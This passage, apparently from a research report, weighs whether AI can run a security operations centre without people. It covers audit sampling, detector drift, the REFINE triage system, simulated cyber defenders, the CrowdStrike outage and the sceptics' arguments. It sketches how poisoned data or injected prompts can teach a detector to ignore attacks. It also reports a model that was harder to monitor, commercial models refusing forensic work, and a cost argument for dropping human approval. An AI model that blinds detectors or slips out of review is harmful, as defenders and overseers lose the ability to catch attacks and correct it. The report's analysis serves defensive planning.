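These figures assume that the checker recognises every missed attack she sees. At the rates in Bono's phishing trial (54 per cent caught with the agent's wrong verdict shown, 83 per cent without it), the 60,000 checks would rise to about 111,000 with the verdict and 72,000 without it. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that an organisation should hide the agent's verdict from the checker.

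### Who or what could make the checks

A human is the obvious choice of auditor, but the system is not fully autonomous if she corrects its verdicts or if it depends on her findings to stay accurate.

A second AI system could check 60,000 alerts quickly, but it would also make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless alerts, it would flag about 600 of them, along with at most about three real attacks. Retraining the first system on those corrections would give it about 200 wrong labels for every right one. To avoid this, the second system would have to investigate each case much more deeply than the first, and it might share the first one's blind spots.

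Checks can also be targeted. A later alert on the same machine could make the system reopen everything it had closed there in the past month. This would catch some attacks that start quietly and become obvious, but the system would get the label only after the attacker had made progress.

Staged attacks require far fewer trials because every trial is an attack. The system in the example misses 5 per cent of real attacks, so an organisation would need 59 independent trials, rather than 60,000, to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one miss. Software could stage the attacks every week and supply the correct labels automatically. But these attacks have the same weakness as those used to test threat hunters. If no one has thought of the connected-app trick, the system can pass every trial and still miss a real attack that uses it.

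Security companies recommend a mixture of these checks. One of them, Secure.com, advises reviewing low-severity alerts that the system closed automatically, running red-team exercises (staged attacks) and hunting for threats that raised no alert, according to *AI-led security centres warned over missed threats* (Lagonsin, 2026). The company also claims that AI detection tools can lose 45 to 50 per cent of their tested accuracy in live use. The article does not explain how Secure.com arrived at that range, so it is weak evidence of how large the loss is.

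### Retraining on new data

Researchers have studied drift most thoroughly in malware detection, where a classifier decides whether a program is malicious. *Trident* (2026) describes the usual remedy, active learning, in which experts periodically label a selection of new programs and engineers retrain the classifier on them. This works, but expert labelling is slow and expensive. According to *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026), labelling new malware means either taking the program apart by hand or running it for a long time in an isolated environment, and neither method scales.

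Much of the research therefore tries to use fewer labels. The detector in *DRMD* (2025) learns when to classify a program and when to pass a risky one to a person. On Android malware spanning several years, it maintained its performance better than standard classifiers did. It reduces the need for human labelling but does not remove it, because people still label the programs it passes on.

*ADAPT* goes further and trains a classifier on some of its own verdicts, known as pseudo-labels. These are available immediately, while real labels can arrive after users have been exposed to new malware. The method suits gradual change, because a classifier that is right about most of today's programs can use those verdicts to learn about tomorrow's slightly different ones. *ADAPT* warns that a naive version can make performance worse, as with the 18 wrongly closed alerts. Sudden change is the most dangerous,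 because the classifier may be confidently wrong about all the new cases.

Retraining a model on the latest month's attacks may also make it worse at recognising older ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *SEED* (2026) points out that this matters because old malware families and patterns often reappear. It adds that security labels are unreliable, since a program's label can flip as opinions change and may go unverified. An attacker doesn't have to know how the model works to benefit from forgetting, and may only have to bring back a method that has been uncommon for a year.

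### Stored cases and written rules

A system can adapt without retraining its model, for example by storing past cases and having the agent look up similar ones when an alert arrives. If the hospital's technicians cause a false alarm on Monday, the agent can consult that case on Tuesday. Deleting a mistaken case from storage is also easier than removing it from a trained model.

But stored cases go out of date. Chen and colleagues give the example of an internet address that analysts used to escalate because it belonged to attackers. Once the firewall blocks the address, alerts about it are harmless, but an agent that relies on the old cases will keep escalating them. The opposite error is more dangerous. An agent may keep dismissing alerts about a server that was once used only for testing but now holds patient records.

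An agent can also write detection rules. After an attack through a connected app, it could write a rule that flags new apps that read an unusual amount of mail. The organisation, or another program, can read the rule and run it on the last three months of logs to see how many false positives it would have caused. Checking that the rule catches attacks is harder, because the logs may contain only one such attack, and a rule that fits it perfectly may miss the next variation.

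Chen and colleagues built REFINE, a system in which a language model reads 100 past alerts with the analysts' decisions and writes triage instructions for an agent. The agent applies the instructions to batches of the same alerts, and the model rewrites them to correct the agent's mistakes, starting with missed threats. REFINE keeps only versions that lead the agent to escalate every threat among the 100 alerts, then chooses the one that closes the most harmless alerts. If no version qualifies, the alerts go to human analysts.

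The researchers tested REFINE on four types of alert from a large company's SOC. For alerts about stolen password data, the share of correct verdicts on the 100 alerts rose from 22 to 91 per cent, with no threats missed. They also tested the finished instructions on 150 later alerts of each type. REFINE caught every threat in three of the types but missed 19 per cent in the fourth. Two general-purpose methods of improving instructions missed 42 to 51 per cent of the threats in that fourth type.

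The perfect scores on the first 100 alerts were partly by design, because REFINE rejects any instructions that miss a threat in those alerts. The later alerts are a better test, but some of the samples are small. One type included only five later threats, and a system that misses 45 per cent of such threats on average would still have a 5 per cent chance of catching all five.

REFINE updates automatically, but it still depends on people because its labels are the analysts' own decisions. Chen and colleagues say these reflect the company's priorities and tolerance of risk, not a universal ground truth. If the analysts overlooked an attack, REFINE would learn to overlook it too, and the miss would count as a success. REFINE relearns when its accuracy falls significantly or when spot checks find a threat among the alerts it closed. It uses only recent decisions each time, so outdated cases don't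 mislead it, but this also exposes it to the forgetting that *SEED* describes.

### Practice in simulated networks

Reinforcement learning is one way around the shortage of labels. A program defends a simulated network, gains or loses points for what happens, and gradually learns which actions lose it the fewest points. The score is always correct because the simulator records which machines the attacker controls.

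The best-known tests of such defenders are the CAGE Challenges, contests organised by the Technical Cooperation Program, a defence research partnership of five countries. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) explains that teams submit defenders that must remove an attacker while keeping the network usable. Even successful defenders can be fragile. In *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, King, Bowman and Huang (2025) tested one of the top two entries from the second challenge. It combined two specialists, one for an attacker who heads straight for the most important server and one for an attacker who explores the whole network first, with a rule for choosing between them. They then made the attackers do nothing about half the time. In the worst case, the defender chose the wrong specialist for the slowed explorer,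 and its losses grew roughly twentyfold.

McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, found similar problems in MiniCAGE, a copy of the second challenge's network. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, tested the fourth challenge's two standard defenders, KEEP and H-MARL, against an attacker focused on doing damage. The best possible score is zero in both simulators, but their scales are not comparable.

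| Simulator | Change after training | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCAGE | The attacker explores instead of heading for the target | −19.0 | −104.1 |
| MiniCAGE | The attacker moves first in each turn, not second | −17.2 | −72.7 |
| CAGE 4 (KEEP) | The attacker concentrates on damage | −187 | −1,116 |
| CAGE 4 (H-MARL) | The attacker concentrates on damage | −136 | −843 |

Some of these losses reflect a harder opponent. Even a MiniCAGE defender trained against the exploring attacker scored −61.0, so lack of practice explains only about 43 points of the −104.1. The change in turn order is clearer evidence of fragility, because a defender trained with the attacker moving first scored −15.8, compared with −72.7 for one that was not. Training with a random turn order raised the score to −28.4. Varied training helps, but someone has to think of what to vary. Of the 66 papers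 that McFadden and colleagues reviewed, 35 per cent did not deal with changing conditions, most often because they assumed an attacker who never changes.

Better design can solve part of the problem. King and colleagues at the security company Cybermonic represent the network as a graph of machines and connections instead of a fixed list. When they renumbered the machines, the scores of their two most flexible defenders changed by less than 2 per cent, while a version tied to the original order did almost as badly as one acting at random. The flexible defenders also coped with an added or removed machine without retraining, but struggled when eight more users' computers joined the 13-machine network. Cybermonic later entered KEEP, one of the defenders in the table, in the fourth challenge. This design handles changes in the organisation much better than changes in the attacker.

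An unsupervised system that retrained itself every month might replace a good defender with a much worse one by bad luck. Rice and colleagues trained KEEP from scratch three times with a slightly corrected version of its published method, changing only the random starting conditions. One copy matched the published defender's score of about −191, while the worst scored −317. The system would therefore need a reliable test before each replacement. The CAGE 4 score is a doubtful test because the simulator deducts a point for every order to restore a machine, even an order it discards because the defender is still busy with something else. These deductions account for 41 per cent of the points KEEP loses.

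### Outside the simulator

Simulators leave out most of what happens in a real network. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) warns that a defender may learn to exploit quirks of the simulator and then behave poorly and unpredictably elsewhere. If a simulation has no ordinary users, the defender may also learn to stop attacks by methods that would disrupt people's work on a real network.

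Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, trained defenders in a simulator and then tested them on a network of 37 virtual machines with simulated users and an automated attacker. For two hours the defender could shut down machines or disconnect them. The best defender stopped the attack with less overall harm than a hand-written rule, which blocked the attacker effectively but disrupted much more work because it responded to every alert. Five people with experience of reading logs did better than any of the programs, with the least overall harm and the best handling of false positives.

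Attacking agents also lose some skill when they move between simulators. *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (Saika, Du and Piplai, 2026) found that agents that won 60.5 per cent of the time in one simulator won 45.2 per cent of the time in another without further training, though they lost no skill when moved between very similar simulators.

*FOE-Dreamer* (2026) avoids the move by training its defender in an emulated company network that runs real software. Practice there is slow, so the program builds its own model of the network and does most of its learning in that model. The emulated network still has no real users or attackers. As of November 2026, Rice and colleagues knew of no organisation using a defender that had learned its responses by reinforcement learning in a live network. A hospital, for example, could hardly let a defender learn by trial and error on its medication server.

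### Deliberately corrupted training data

An attacker can mislead a system that learns from what it observes by feeding it misleading data, which is called data poisoning. Suppose the hospital's system raises an alert when the nightly upload to an outside service is more than twice the previous month's average, and the average is 2 gigabytes. An intruder who raises the nightly upload to just under twice the previous month's average each month can reach almost 4 gigabytes a night in the first month, 8 in the second and 64 in the fifth without an alert. A fixed limit of 4 gigabytes would have caught the intruder in the second month, but it would also have raised false alarms when the hospital bought a new scanner that produced larger images.

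An attacker can corrupt labels as well. If they set off hundreds of harmless alerts that resemble their real method, analysts or the system will close them, and the next version of the system will learn to treat such alerts as safe. A successful prompt injection would normally spoil only one verdict, but if the system stores that verdict as an example, the mistake can spread to later cases that contain no planted text.

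Attackers already try to learn how detectors respond. According to *Trident*, malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public detection tools. Yet *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* finds that existing methods of adapting to drift do not account for deliberate attempts to fool the detector. That paper studies malware disguised to escape detection, not poisoning, but methods that do not account for disguised malware are unlikely to withstand poisoning, which is more complex and takes more patience.

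One defence against poisoning is to keep a set of recorded attacks that no new data can alter, and to reject any update that makes the system miss one of them. Another is to limit how far the system's baseline for normal activity can move in a month. Both make poisoning harder, but they also slow adaptation to legitimate changes. Neither would protect against a new attack method that is missing from the recordings and that the attacker has trained the system to ignore.

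### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

A defensive update can also do great harm without any attacker. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent new detection rules to its Falcon sensor, a program that watches for attacks on customers' computers. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the rules were meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, so the update was the kind of adaptation a SOC needs. The rules crashed Windows, and CrowdStrike withdrew them 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that they had by then affected 8.5 million devices.

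That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. Withdrawing the rules did not repair the computers that had already crashed. Microsoft published instructions for manual repair and assigned hundreds of engineers to help customers. In the invented ransomware attack, the hospital lost a third of one file server. An update like CrowdStrike's could have stopped every online Windows computer in the building.

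CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that rules of this type had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier rules accepted anything in the 21st field, so the sensor never needed the missing value. One of the new rules required a specific value there, and the sensor tried to read it from beyond the end of the list, in memory it should not have accessed. Because the sensor runs in the core of Windows, this error crashed the whole computer.

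CrowdStrike had a program that checked new rules, but the program shared their mistaken assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values, so it approved them. The company relied on this check, on tests it had run in March, and on four earlier releases that had worked. None of those had used the 21st field. An unsupervised system that tests its own updates could make the same mistake if the test shares an assumption with the update, and a long record of successful updates would not reveal it.

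CrowdStrike released new versions of the sensor program in stages, but not new detection rules. If 1 per cent of the affected machines had received the rules first, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the company could have stopped there. It has since introduced staged releases for rules, tests for every field, and controls that let customers choose when to install new rules. Software could carry out a staged release without human help, because crashed computers stop reporting and the system can halt the update when that happens.

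This would not work for an update that makes the system miss attacks. The computers in the first group would keep running and would probably raise fewer alerts than before. An automated release process that checked only for crashes and false alarms would count the drop in alerts as an improvement and send the update to every other machine.

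## Which gap is hardest, and whether full autonomy is possible

Specialists who doubt that AI will ever run a SOC alone disagree about what would stop it, and several made their best-known claims before the strongest models of 2026 appeared. In April 2026 a model finished AISI's simulated company network for the first time, and in December two models solved a much harder one, Zero Energy. A sceptic's 2025 claim that machines lack an attacker's inventiveness may therefore be out of date.

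### The sceptics' reasons and their dates

The advisory firm Gartner made the boldest forecast in the subtitle of *Predict 2025*, published on 18 December 2024: "There Will Never Be an Autonomous SOC". Its reason was that people will always contribute critical skills. In March 2025 Gartner analyst Pete Shoard went further in The Nation's *Can security operations ever be fully autonomous?* (2025), calling complete automation impossible because it would require flawless accuracy. He added that ten new problems arise by the time a team has automated something. Gartner's *SOC automation challenges and the reality of AI integration* (2025), published in November, gives emerging threats and the need for human oversight as the reasons against full autonomy. At a Sydney conference in March 2026, Gartner (2026) shifted its emphasis slightly, advising SOCs to operate more independently while keeping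 people in critical decisions.

It makes more sense to judge a system by whether it keeps its mistakes within limits the organisation has accepted than to demand flawless accuracy, as Shoard does. No staffed SOC could meet that standard either. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts working without AI caught only 79 per cent of the malicious emails. Shoard's point about new problems is stronger because it concerns adaptation.

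Chuvakin wrote his list of reasons within a year of Gartner's forecast. After unwritten knowledge, he names adaptable attackers and poor data. He limits the argument about attackers to the short and medium term and makes "no promises" about the long term. He also warns that matching a bad SOC is too low a standard, because an organisation that only forwards its alerts by email already has a terrible SOC with no people in it.

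In June 2025, according to Cybersecurity Dive, Chuvakin told a Gartner conference that he could not imagine AI soon hunting the best state-backed hackers, because "as of today, humans still outsmart machines". In January 2026, he wrote in *Is Your SOC a "Frantic Triage Unit"?* (Chuvakin, 2026) that AI in the SOC was moving past hype into something real. He was describing agents that help a SOC, and people could still run it.

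Mayoral-Vilches's doubts about Level 5, published in June 2025, were partly ethical and legal. Yet the same paper says that fully autonomous defence "may well be attainable in the coming years". These statements are consistent if he thinks engineers could build such a system but society might not want it. In *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (February 2026), Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues described people moving from doing the work to supervising it, but worried that people may be unable to supervise machines that plan at superhuman speed. Across 54 hacking challenges, their system CAI was 11 times faster than human experts overall, but slower on the challenges rated hardest.

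Kaspersky (2026) does not single out one obstacle. Its first concern is ordinary engineering, because agents cope worse than analysts with missing data, and no AI product will make up for disordered data and procedures. It also points out that an invented fact only annoys an analyst in a supervised SOC, but an unsupervised system could act on it across thousands of machines at once. For the next year or two, it sees the autonomous SOC as something to work towards rather than achieve.

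Gartner's "never", Chuvakin's list and Mayoral-Vilches's doubts about Level 5 all predate the AISI results. Those results weaken one of the sceptics' reasons, the attacker's superior ingenuity, which was also the core of Forrester's argument in 2022. They don't affect the arguments about unwritten knowledge, poor data or the need for oversight.

### The case for removing people

The opposing case begins with the speed of attacks. Three security companies publish measurements of this: CrowdStrike (2026), Palo Alto Networks (in KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026*, 2026) and Google's Mandiant (Kutscher, 2026, in *M-Trends 2026*).

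| Who measured it | What they timed | Result for 2025 | Earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | First foothold to another machine, in criminal attacks | Average 29 minutes, fastest 27 seconds | About 48 minutes (2024) |
| Palo Alto Networks | Entry to data theft, in the fastest quarter of cases | 72 minutes | 285 minutes (2024) |
| Mandiant | First entry to hand-off to a second criminal group | Median 22 seconds | Over 8 hours (2022) |
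| Mandiant | Time an intruder goes undetected | Median 14 days | 11 days (2024) |

In a later report on threat hunting, CrowdStrike (2026) describes a criminal group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. A night analyst who has to read the evidence, ring a manager and wait for an answer will often be too late to stop an attack this fast.

The 22-second figure applies only where one group breaks in and passes the access to another. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* puts this pattern at 9 per cent of Mandiant's investigations. The hand-off is quick because the first group now installs the second group's tools as it breaks in, so the damage need not follow 22 seconds later. In espionage cases, the median intruder went undetected for 122 days, and waiting 20 minutes for approval makes no difference after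 that long.

The case also rests on volume. CrowdStrike's threat hunters sift more than 14 million leads a day and send customers about 36,000 notifications a year, according to Security Management's *Artificial Intelligence Is the Weapon and the Target, CrowdStrike Report Finds* (2026). That is roughly 140,000 leads for each notification, so software must already discard nearly all of them. Help Net Security's *Why SOCs are moving toward autonomous security operations in 2026* (2026), a promotional article, reports that a mid-sized company receives over 4,000 alerts a day. At ten minutes each, reading them all would take 83 analysts working eight-hour shifts.

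Organisations can prevent some of those alerts. *Prepare Your SOC for AI* (lopes.id, 2026) gives the example of an alert that fires every week because a colleague keeps using an administrator account with full privileges for a routine task. An analyst or an AI agent could dismiss it each time, but if the organisation blocks the account until a request to use it is approved, the alert becomes rare and worth reading.

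The remaining part of the case is that supervision which rarely corrects anything buys little, and with some numbers it does harm. Let *q* be the share of proposed actions that are mistaken, *r* the chance that a reviewer stops a mistaken one, *M* the cost of carrying it out, and *D* the cost of delaying a correct one. If the reviewer never blocks a correct action, asking for approval pays only when:

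q × r × M > (1 − q) × D

For the hospital's medication server, a needless shutdown costs $2 million, and a 20-minute delay in a real attack costs $150,000. If the reviewer stops half the mistakes, requiring her approval saves money only when more than about 13 per cent of the proposed shutdowns are mistaken. If the system were right 99 times in 100, the hospital would lose about $138,000 per decision by waiting for her. If only 9 per cent of its alarms were real, as with the system described earlier, her review would save the hospital nearly $900,000 per decision.

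So a sufficiently accurate system should not have to wait for permission, even before a drastic step. But this only justifies removing the person in the loop who would approve each action, and full autonomy requires much more than that. A playbook can isolate a laptop in seconds under rules that people approved months ago, and somebody can review the decision the next morning, when *D* is zero. People can still review a sample of decisions afterwards, however fast or numerous those decisions are.

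A low correction rate also does not show that the reviewer is unnecessary. She may correct little because the system is good, or because she approves whatever it shows her, as the analysts in Bono's trial tended to do when the verdict was "harmless". To distinguish the two, lopes.id suggests hiding the agent's verdict from her at first and occasionally giving her an old attack with the names changed. If she catches these planted attacks and finds few others, the correction rate is probably low because the system is good.

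Security teams are moving towards autonomy within limits. Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows* (2026) reports a poll of 534 security and IT leaders by Strike48, a company that sells agents. Of them, 74 per cent had deployed agents in their SOC, up from 36 per cent in May. Thirty per cent let agents act with "high or full autonomy", 23 per cent let them act within set boundaries, and 47 per cent had people carry out or approve each action. In Help Net Security's *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act* (2026), the security company Exaforce says its customers start with recommendations, then let the AI act alone on kinds of alert where it has a good record.

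Nearly everyone in this debate has a commercial interest in it. The companies that measure how fast attacks happen also sell faster responses to them. Among those who want to keep people involved, Fuchs argues that people remain essential for approving high-stakes actions, writing for SANS, which trains analysts. Aaron Bugal of Sophos argues in PCQuest's *Agentic AI in cybersecurity* that a person should be able to interrupt any action that could affect essential systems, and Sophos provides detection and response to more than 60,000 customers. Gartner sells advice to the managers who run SOCs. An AI system that needs skilled people beside it suits almost all of these businesses, so their agreement on that arrangement deserves less weight than it otherwise would.

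### Three ways to rank the gaps

If software can check whether a task succeeded, a developer can train a system on that task by repetition, and a SOC can detect failures without a person watching. If a gap has narrowed as models improved, waiting is more likely to help. If an organisation can work around a gap through limits, insurance or redesign, it may not need the missing ability.

| Requirement | Can software check success? | Has the gap narrowed? | Can an organisation work around it? |
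|---|---|---|---|
| Creative intuition | Yes for finding flaws; for hunting, only on staged attacks | Greatly in attack; little evidence in hunting | Partly, by fixing flaws and dividing up the network |
| Moral decision-making | Consistency only | Unclear; larger models are not always more coherent | Largely, by setting priorities in advance |
| Staying within authority | Mostly; forbidden actions leave records | Disputed; AISI and OpenAI report opposite trends | Largely, through limits that other software enforces |
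| Transparency | Records yes; reasons only by rerunning cases | It widened with GPT-6 Astra | Partly, with full records and fixed code for drastic actions |
| Adaptation | Crashes and false alarms yes; missed attacks no | Somewhat, but the best methods still learn from analysts | Partly, with staged attacks and a simpler network |

Moral decision-making is the hardest gap to check automatically. Software can test whether a model gives the same answer when someone rewords the question, but not whether a shutdown that harmed patients was justified. Missed attacks are the next hardest to check, and they affect both hunting and adaptation. XBOW's makers could build a checker that opens a web page to see whether a planted script runs. Mayoral-Vilches calls such checkers scripted tests, which reduce false positives but cannot settle a case their programmers did not foresee. No such checker exists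 to confirm that a network contains no intruder.

The order changes if the gaps are ranked by how much progress has been made on them. The gap in creative intuition, which Forrester thought AI could never close, has narrowed the most, at least for attackers. Transparency becomes the hardest, because OpenAI found in its own tests that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than the model before it. Adaptation falls in between. Cybersecurity Dive reports that at the conference in June 2025, Microsoft's Hammad Rajjoub predicted that agents would be able to improve and modify themselves within a year and a half, or by December 2026. REFINE, the triage system described earlier, does rewrite its own instructions, but it depends on analysts' decisions to learn.

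Ranking the gaps by how easily they can be worked around gives a third order, in which moral decision-making is one of the easier problems. A hospital's directors can decide in advance which servers the system may shut down and for what reasons. Kaspersky describes designs in which a language model investigates but fixed code decides whether to isolate a machine, and others in which the AI cannot switch off log collection. Such workarounds remove some autonomy. One framework on Kaspersky's list requires two check-ins with an analyst, which Kaspersky concedes scales the autonomy back considerably.

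Insurance is only a partial solution. An insurer could cover a $2 million shutdown expected once in 20 years for $100,000 a year plus its margin, but only if it trusted the estimate. If 1,000 hospitals ran the same model, one fault could lead to 1,000 claims on the same day, much as CrowdStrike's July 2024 update crashed millions of computers. A payout would also not undo harm to a patient.

Redesign can partly solve the problem of unwritten knowledge. Cisco's *The architectural reality of the agentic SOC* (2026) proposes recording facts that staff keep in their heads, such as that a certain server is always busy at two in the morning. That would answer some of Chuvakin's objection. But somebody has to keep the record current, and an intruder who learned of the entry could copy data at that hour without standing out. According to lopes.id, obstacles outside the AI also often block automated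 response. The tools may have no interface that software can use, or the containment steps may exist only in one person's memory.

The same author points out that a commercial model may refuse to help investigate an attack, because the code an investigator needs to examine looks the same as the code an attacker wants to write. None of the sceptics lists this obstacle. After the breach in July 2026, commercial services blocked Hugging Face's forensic work, so it used a model on its own computers instead. Any organisation could work around the obstacle by preparing such a model in advance.

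Missed attacks have no comparable remedy. Limits cannot make a system notice what it has overlooked, and staged attacks reveal only the weaknesses somebody thought to test. This makes adaptation the hardest of the five gaps for full autonomy in the strict sense, with hunting close behind for the same reason. Moral decision-making is harder to measure, but people can settle much of it before they stop supervising the system.

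### Impossible, not yet possible, or unwise

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one: that full autonomy is impossible, that nobody can achieve it yet, and that it would be unwise even if somebody could. Gartner's reports call full autonomy "impossible", partly because of the need for oversight. That need is a reason to keep people involved, but it does not show that a machine would fail without them. Kaspersky says that Gartner's "never" still rings true in 2026, but evidence from one year can only support the claim that nobody can achieve full autonomy yet.

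Whether full autonomy is impossible also depends on what "all conditions" means. If it means every attack anyone could devise, full autonomy is impossible, but so is a fully reliable human SOC. If it means doing at least as well as a good staffed SOC in whatever conditions arise, one working example would refute the claim of impossibility, and supporting that claim would require an argument that holds for any future system. The closest argument is that nobody can learn from attacks that leave no trace, but this limits human and automated SOCs equally, so it gives no reason to think that people must always do better.

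The evidence for "not yet" is much better. No published test shows a system fully meeting any of the five requirements, and the models in the hunting test of April 2026 fell far short, though newer ones may do better. A system would overturn the claim by passing the year-long adaptation test in a working organisation, with an independent team staging attacks that the system's makers had not seen. Strike48's poll, in which 30 per cent of leaders report high or full autonomy, doesn't overturn it, because the poll merges the two categories and did not measure missed attacks.

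A short probation would not supply it either. In PCQuest, Bugal recommends reviewing an autonomous system's decisions for the first 90 to 180 days. At the earlier rate of 100 random checks a day, even a checker who recognised every missed attack she saw would have a 41 per cent chance of seeing none in 180 days.

Someone who thinks full autonomy is possible but unwise may accept that a system passes every test and still object that nobody could properly answer for its mistakes (the responsibility gap discussed earlier) or that a rare error could be disastrous. Evidence about disasters accumulates slowly. If 100 hospitals ran such systems for a year without a disaster, the true rate could still be about 3 per cent per hospital per year, and higher if they all depended on the same model. The best evidence against this view would be a comparison over several years in which organisations with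 supervisors suffered at least as much harm as those without, including harm from rare and severe errors. The comparison would not settle who should answer for the harm, which is partly a question for legislators.

The case for human supervisors may weaken over time partly because automation erodes their skills. In The Nation, Shoard reports Gartner's prediction that automation will erode the basic analytical skills of 75 per cent of SOC teams by 2030. Infosecurity Magazine cites a Swimlane survey in which 24 per cent of SOC analysts already felt that AI had limited their ability to build skills. A trial in 2030 might then show that supervisors add little, partly because they no longer practise the work they are supposed to check.
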